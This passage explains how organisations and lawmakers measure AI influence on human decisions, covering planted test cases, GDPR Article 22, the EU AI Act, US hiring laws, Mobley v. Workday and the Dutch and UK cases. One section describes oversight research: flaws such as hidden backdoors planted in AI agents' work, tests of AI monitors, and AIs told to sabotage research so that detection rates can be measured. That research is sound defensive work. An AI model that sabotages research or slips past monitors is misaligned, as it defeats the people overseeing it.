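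The software on the platform described earlier checks 10 million posts a day and flags 100,000, of which the software or a moderator removes 95,000. If moderators read 3,000 of the other 9.9 million posts and would remove three, the software is leaving up about 9,900 posts a day that moderators would remove. The plausible range is wide, from about 2,000 to 29,000, but even the top of it is well below the 95,000 removals.

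### What planted cases measure

People have to work out the right answer to a discarded case afterwards, and they may disagree about it. A *planted case* is a test case with a known right answer, added to the normal flow of work to see whether people catch a mistake.

Pistillo and colleagues point to two US precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories face sanctions unless they process test samples alongside those from real patients. Only the examiners know the correct results for the test samples.

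Planted cases can measure how often referees catch faults, which case records alone can't do. The 6 per cent rework rate in the earlier example could mean that few drafts are faulty or that referees miss most of the faults. Suppose Nevada's appeals office inserted a serious fault into some drafts and referees corrected 20 per cent of them. If referees catch real faults equally often, about 30 per cent of ordinary drafts are faulty (6 ÷ 0.2). This estimate depends on the planted faults being about as hard to notice as real ones. A wrong statute number is easy to plant and spot, but a missing document may be harder to plant and to spot. The office would also have to remove any planted faults that referees missed before the rulings reached claimants.

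A caseworker who rejected every AI recommendation would catch every planted mistake, so a high detection rate doesn't mean that people judge well. The office should also plant cases in which the AI output is right and count how often staff reject those.

Even with both kinds, the test does not measure most of the influence a recommendation can have on sound cases. Someone could spot every planted flaw and still follow the AI whenever both options are defensible, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial usually did. Measuring that influence requires varying the recommendation on sound cases.

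### Planting flaws in the work of AI agents

Two proposals from 2026 would extend tests with planted cases to companies that use AI agents to develop new AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system. The company would report the share of planted flaws that got past both the AI monitors and the people who review what the monitors flag.

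It matters where the flaws go in. Suppose the monitors flag 90 per cent of them, automatic filtering passes on half of the flagged ones, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of what reaches them:

share caught = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

A company that planted flaws only in the reviewers' queue would report catching 80 per cent of them, although 64 per cent of all flaws would go undetected. At Anthropic, where employees read only about one flag in 2,000, the filtering step could matter more than anything the reviewers do.

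Apollo Research has run tests of this kind on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review cases after the monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to name the decisions that only people may authorise, such as starting a large training run. The company would occasionally give the responsible people a deliberately flawed AI proposal and report how often they overrode it. A low override rate would be good evidence of rubber-stamping, but a high rate would be harder to interpret because such decisions are rare. If a company planted ten proposals in a year and its managers overrode eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. After the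 first test, the few senior people who make these decisions would also probably read every proposal as a possible test.

An earlier paper, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), proposes instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's working environment and counting how many attempts the company's oversight detects. The paper notes that an AI told to sabotage research may not behave like one that does so unprompted, and that a controlled copy is less realistic than real work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) objects that this mostly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work. A company could partly answer the objection by reporting separately how many attempts a person caught.

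Chan and colleagues also propose a method that needs no planted flaws. The company would randomly sample code changes and analyses that its AI systems produced, record what kind of human review each one had, and track the defects found later. These defects are real, so nobody has to guess what a realistic flaw looks like. But the company can count only the defects that someone eventually discovers, whereas it knows exactly how many flaws it planted in a test.

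Bodkin and colleagues would test people's understanding directly. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would expose a manager who had approved something she didn't understand. A planted flaw might not expose her, because she might happen to notice it. The audit would not show how far the AI had shaped her decision, since she might understand a proposal because the AI had explained it.

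### When people know about the test

Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted cases probably overstate how much people catch in ordinary work, because people who suspect a test behave differently. Laboratory staff can generally tell which samples are part of a test, even though they don't know the results. They can take extra care with those samples, and the score then shows what the laboratory can do at its best. An airport screener can't tell in advance which bag will contain a fictitious weapon, so she has to watch all of them.

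The extra care can also be a reason to run the tests. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly. If an office plants cases year-round and staff can't recognise them, that extra checking becomes part of ordinary work. The detection rate then reflects how the office works while the tests are running, but not how it worked before or how it would work if they stopped.

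The share of cases that are planted also matters, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. An office that plants mistakes in a tenth of its cases, when real ones occur in one in 1,000, may therefore find its staff more alert than they normally are.

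The office can test for these effects by comparing the share of planted mistakes that staff catch with the share of real ones. It can estimate how many real mistakes staff missed through a blind second review of a random sample of accepted cases. Suppose staff caught 40 real mistakes over some period and the sample suggests they missed another 60, so they caught 40 per cent. If they caught 90 per cent of the planted mistakes over the same period, the planted ones were too obvious, too frequent or too easy to recognise as tests.

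## Court rulings, statutes and official investigations

A judge or regulator usually has to answer yes or no on whether a rule applies, while an organisation studying its own screening tool can report a range, such as a flip share between 30 and 40 per cent. Lawmakers have therefore written thresholds into statutes, such as "based solely on automated processing" and "materially influence". Some thresholds concern the AI's contribution to the decision and others the person's, so the same office can fall under one rule but not another.

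### When a credit score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

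Read literally, the article would stop applying as soon as an employee signed the decision. A German woman's dispute with the credit agency SCHUFA tested that reading. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had scored her, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

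In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. That decision was solely automated because software alone had produced the score. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's decision on the loan counted, SCHUFA, the credit agency that supplied the score, would not have to explain it, and the lender generally could not because it did not have the details.

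The Court did not examine what the bank's staff did, because it treated the score itself as the decision and had no need to. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* instead takes the ruling to mean that human involvement at the bank didn't matter, because staff followed the score almost every time.

For evidence of the score's influence, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). That finding corresponds to *p*₁ in the recommendation effect, the refusal rate for applicants with low scores. It doesn't provide *p*₀, the rate at which the same applicants would have been refused with acceptable scores. Suppose banks refuse 95 per cent of applicants with low scores. If they would have refused 90 per cent of the same people with acceptable scores, perhaps because most were already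 behind on other loans, the low score raises refusals by only 5 percentage points. If they would have refused 20 per cent, it raises refusals by 75 points.

A bank could test which is closer to the truth by having staff decide a sample of applications without the score. A refused applicant can't run that test, so a legal rule requiring it would protect almost nobody. The Court's weaker standard is easier to use, but it could also cover a score that only predicts what the bank would have done anyway.

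The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, by allowing an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

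White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own. The existing article and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply until the two sides adopt a new text.

### Meaningful human involvement

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee routinely apply automated results "without any actual influence on the result". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

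The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The rule has been in force since 5 February 2026. The Act also allows more automation than before, because organisations can generally make solely automated decisions if they tell people, let them contest the result and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data such as health records.

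California's privacy regulations define what counts as human involvement in a decision. The person must know how to interpret the automated tool's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated tools apply when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision, such as a hiring decision, without this involvement. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on them.

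Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially helped a person decide, for example by supplying a key factor, but the regulator dropped that part. An employer can therefore fall outside these rules if its recruiter carefully reviews an AI ranking of 50 applicants, however much the ranking influences her. California's separate employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to tools that merely facilitate a human decision, so they could still cover the same ranking.

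A person and the software can both contribute a lot to decisions. If caseworkers stop 70 per cent of claims when the software recommends stopping and 40 per cent when it recommends paying, they depart from 30 per cent of the recommendations to stop and 40 per cent of the recommendations to pay. That looks like meaningful involvement, but changing the recommendation would still change at least 30 per cent of the outcomes.

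The override rate is a poor measure of the software's power, but it is more useful for testing the person's influence. Compared with applying every output automatically, the person's final review makes a difference in exactly the cases they override. In Poland's job centres, clerks overrode just under one case in 100, although a regulator would also have to look for their workarounds.

### Material influence under the EU AI Act

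The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's introductory text defines not materially influencing the outcome as having no effect on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on its outcome.

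To qualify, a system must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check for departures from earlier decision patterns, or perform a preparatory task. Software that sorts documents by file type would easily qualify. A tool that summarises a claimant's 60-page file is much harder to classify. Its work may look preparatory because it comes before the assessment, but leaving out a hospital stay can change the result.

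A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Software that predicts how well applicants will perform is profiling them, so its vendor can't avoid the high-risk rules by showing that recruiters ignore half its recommendations. For much of the software used in hiring, the Act therefore avoids the need to measure influence.

The Commission published draft guidance in May 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft human involvement can't by itself keep a system out of the high-risk category, though it may support an argument that the system has no material influence. Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that several systems count as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. A vendor therefore can't split a ranking tool into an extractor, a scorer and a sorter and claim that each does only a minor task.

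Vendors that want to use the exemption make the first assessment themselves and must document their reasoning before putting the system on the market, as Hogan Lovells explains. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) bases classification on the vendor's stated purpose, including its marketing and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's examples promote a high-risk use. This catches some evasion, but a vendor can't know before any sale how much weight a particular office will give the output. The three setups that the municipality considered for the same recruitment tool would have given the tool very different amounts of influence.

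The guidelines are not binding, and an amendment has delayed the duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties will apply to hiring, benefits and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

### Weights and outcomes in US law

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A tool meets this definition under the city's rules if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a person's judgement. Employers using such a tool must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

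Weight is easy to check if the employer has a written formula, but it can be a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives 40 per cent of the marks to an AI score, 30 per cent to an interview and 30 per cent to a work sample. The law covers the tool, but if every finalist has an AI score between 78 and 82 and the interview scores run from 20 to 95, the AI can separate two finalists by at most 1.6 marks (0.4 × 4), while the interview can separate them by 22.5 (0.3 × 75). If the same AI score had already removed 950 applicants, the 40 per cent weight would not measure its effect on them.

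The employer also decides whether its tool meets the definition. Wright, Muenster and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't apply because their recruiters had enough discretion. An outsider can't tell which. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that state auditors called the city's enforcement ineffective in December 2025, citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews.

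Connecticut's 2026 law is closer to the definition of decision power. Mills describes the law as covering a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning that the output "meaningfully alters" the outcome. Proving that directly would require comparing outcomes with and without the output, as a field trial does. The law could still cover an employer that had never made this comparison, but both sides would have to rely on weaker evidence.

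| Rule | Threshold | Most direct evidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision, including a score on which others draw strongly | Decisions on similar cases with different scores | In force; EU institutions are considering amendments |
| UK data protection law | No meaningful human involvement | What reviewers examine and how often they change the result | In force since February 2026 |
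| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Exempts some systems without material influence; never those that profile people | The vendor's documents, then tests of the tool in use | High-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output used alone, weighted most or used to overrule | The scoring formula and the rules for departing from it | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy rules | Output used without qualifying human involvement | The reviewer's knowledge, analysis and authority | In force; compliance deadline is January 2027 |
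| Connecticut employment law | Output meaningfully alters the outcome | Outcomes with and without the output | Bar on using AI as a defence since October 2026; main notice duties start in October 2027 |

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known court case about AI screening in hiring concerns Workday, which sells human-resources software. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening features and was rejected every time. He and other applicants say the tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and in 2026 they added a claim of sex discrimination. Workday denies this and says its technology evaluates only job qualifications.

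The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes two of Workday's tools. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The applicants allege that Workday Assessment Connector learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. Workday says the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. The dispute also covers features from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024.

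Workday argued that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. The court replied that the claim was about "participating in the decision-making process", which is broader than automatic rejection. An applicant with a "low" match could therefore have a claim even if a recruiter made the final choice.

The court did not extend agent status to vendors whose software screens only on criteria the employer has chosen. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview those above a cut-off, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. This distinction doesn't depend on how much decision power the software has. An employer's own simple filter might determine 95 per cent of rejections and the vendor's AI score hardly any, yet only the score would count against the vendor in this case. The distinction can also be unclear, for example when an employer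 chooses the required skills and Workday's AI determines which phrases in a CV count as evidence of them.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this a "low bar", and its main effect was to let the court have notices sent to potential members. Applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically. The court left open whether a "good" match, as opposed to a "strong" one, counts as a recommendation.

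None of those facts shows that the AI changed the hiring decision. The court said the applicants could seek an order to stop the practice without proving that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Suppose the tool rates 40 per cent of younger applicants "strong" but only 30 per cent of equally qualified older ones. If recruiters ignore the ratings and interview 10 per cent of each group, the unequal ratings have not led to unequal interview rates. Older applicants might still be able to join the collective, but they would struggle to show that the ratings had cost them money.

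Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites the figure to show the scale of the case. One person can send hundreds of applications, and employers could switch the AI features off, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were rejected or how many rejections AI made.

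In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring this type of age claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She has not decided whether any of the tools discriminates.

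Two other rulings affect what anyone can measure. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday does not control or possess it. Workday can also keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. The applicants may therefore get scores and lists of which employers switched on which features, but have to ask employers separately for records of what recruiters did next. The pymetrics study similarly had data on millions of recommendations but none on employers' decisions.

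On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The applicants have asked to expand the case into a full class action. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Much depends on whether Workday's AI works the same way for everyone or varies too much between employers. Overall figures can hide such variation, as they did in the pymetrics data. If the judge breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, and the question of discrimination would remain open.

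### How the Dutch tax authority treated the families it selected

Official investigators can demand files that researchers and claimants never see. Investigators established a great deal from such files in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but it is still hard to tell how much of the harm the software caused.

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications staff should check by hand. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the country's data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator could reach that conclusion from the model's inputs and the tax authority's records, without estimating how many families would not have been checked under a different model.

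Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials who received a high-risk file were not told why the model had selected it. An official in that position can't check whether the reason is sound. She can only search the file for something wrong, and childcare paperwork often contains a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

The consequences of finding one could be ruinous, because officials often reclaimed the whole year's benefit over a minor error. A parliamentary inquiry condemned this all-or-nothing approach in 2020, and it criticised judges for having upheld it for years. The rule came from people's reading of the law and had nothing to do with the model. The two multiplied each other:

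expected loss = chance of a check × chance that the check finds an error × amount reclaimed

Suppose the model raises a family's chance of a check from 1 to 10 per cent, half of all checks find an error, and officials reclaim €10,000 when they find one. The family's expected loss rises from €50 to €500. If officials reclaimed only the €300 in dispute, it would rise from €1.50 to €15. The model has the same effect on who gets checked in both cases, but it adds about 33 times more to the family's expected loss when officials reclaim €10,000.

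The number of victims is a poor measure of the model's influence, because fraud teams also selected some families without it, by investigating all the clients of a childminding agency they suspected. To estimate the model's share, an investigator would need to know how each family was selected and what officials found in a random sample of families treated the same way. Random checks on Dutch student grants provided the second kind of evidence, but for a different government agency.

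### Refusal rates by colour in UK visa decisions

From 2015 the UK Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly based on nationality. An official still decided each application. In a 2017 report on visa offices in Croydon and Istanbul, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration found that officials refused few green applications and a far larger share of red ones.

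The gap in refusal rates mixes the tool's influence with real differences between the applications, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the colours. A tool that predicted refusals well but had no influence on officials would produce the same pattern, and so would a useless tool that officials followed blindly.

Suppose officials refuse 4 per cent of green applications and 45 per cent of red ones, a gap of 41 points. An inspector gives a sample of the files to other officials, hides the colours and allows the same time for each. They refuse 8 per cent of the green files and 33 per cent of the red ones:

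gap without colours = 33 − 8 = 25 points

gap due to the tool = 41 − 25 = 16 points

The 16 points include the effects of both attention and the label. If officials normally spend five minutes on a green file and half an hour on a red one, they will find more problems in the red files even if they ignore the colour when deciding. The reviewers should see only what the applicant originally sent, because a red rating may have led someone to add interview notes or extra checks to the file.

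The remaining 25 points are not necessarily fair either. The reviewers can still see each applicant's nationality and may distrust the same nationalities that the tool rates as risky. Past refusals can also feed into later risk ratings, so a nationality that officials refused too often could get more red ratings and then more refusals. A blind review of one year's files would include the effects of that history in its baseline. The inspector could test whether nationality affects the reviewers' decisions by changing only the nationality on a copy of each file and seeing whether the decisions changed.

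The Home Office described the tool as a way of allocating work. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of the campaign group Foxglove. The Home Office stopped using it in August 2020, before a judge could decide whether the colours had influenced officials unlawfully, so the department never had to produce a comparison like the one above.

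### What thresholds catch and what they encourage

Without a threshold for how much AI must influence a decision, a law on AI decisions would either exempt any decision a human signs or cover every decision that uses a spreadsheet. The SCHUFA ruling prevents a company from splitting a decision so that one party can explain it while another is responsible for it. A test of meaningful human involvement also gives a regulator good grounds to challenge reviews as short as those alleged against some health insurers.

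Employers can also learn from a threshold what they need to be able to document. California's definition requires knowledge, analysis and authority. An employer could give its recruiters an hour's training, add a box confirming that they considered other information and write a policy allowing them to reject any recommendation. These steps might help a recruiter who had wanted to disagree but feared getting into trouble, or they might leave every hire unchanged. In laboratory experiments, people who were completely free to ignore an AI's recommendation still followed it most of the time.

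Some employers may change their hiring process just enough to fall outside a legal rule. A New York employer could lower the AI score from 40 to 33 per cent of the marks and raise the interview to 34, so the score no longer carried the most weight. If hiring decisions stayed the same, the employer would have avoided the audit without giving people more control.

Some of this is arguably worth accepting. Real review requires training, access to files and authority to override, though these don't guarantee it. A regulator can check for them even at a small firm that makes too few decisions for a statistical test. Requiring proof of a tool's influence would be worse if it meant that only large employers' tools could be regulated. Paperwork can also be useful later, since a false record of careful review may be easier to disprove than a vague claim that somebody looked.

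But a threshold that depends on records can discourage employers from measuring how often their recruiters defer to the AI. An employer that finds they nearly always defer has created evidence against itself, when without the test it could have pointed to its override policy. Letting lawyers run the tests may keep the results out of court, as it did for Workday.

A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring the same small test from every large user of a tool. Each year, the organisation would send a random sample of cases, including discarded ones, to reviewers who can't see the AI output, and report how often their decisions differed from the official ones. Two reviewers would judge some of these cases, to measure how much reviewers disagree without AI. An organisation could still pick lenient reviewers or prepare them for the exercise, so the regulator would need to draw the sample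 itself and keep the right to have outsiders recheck the files.
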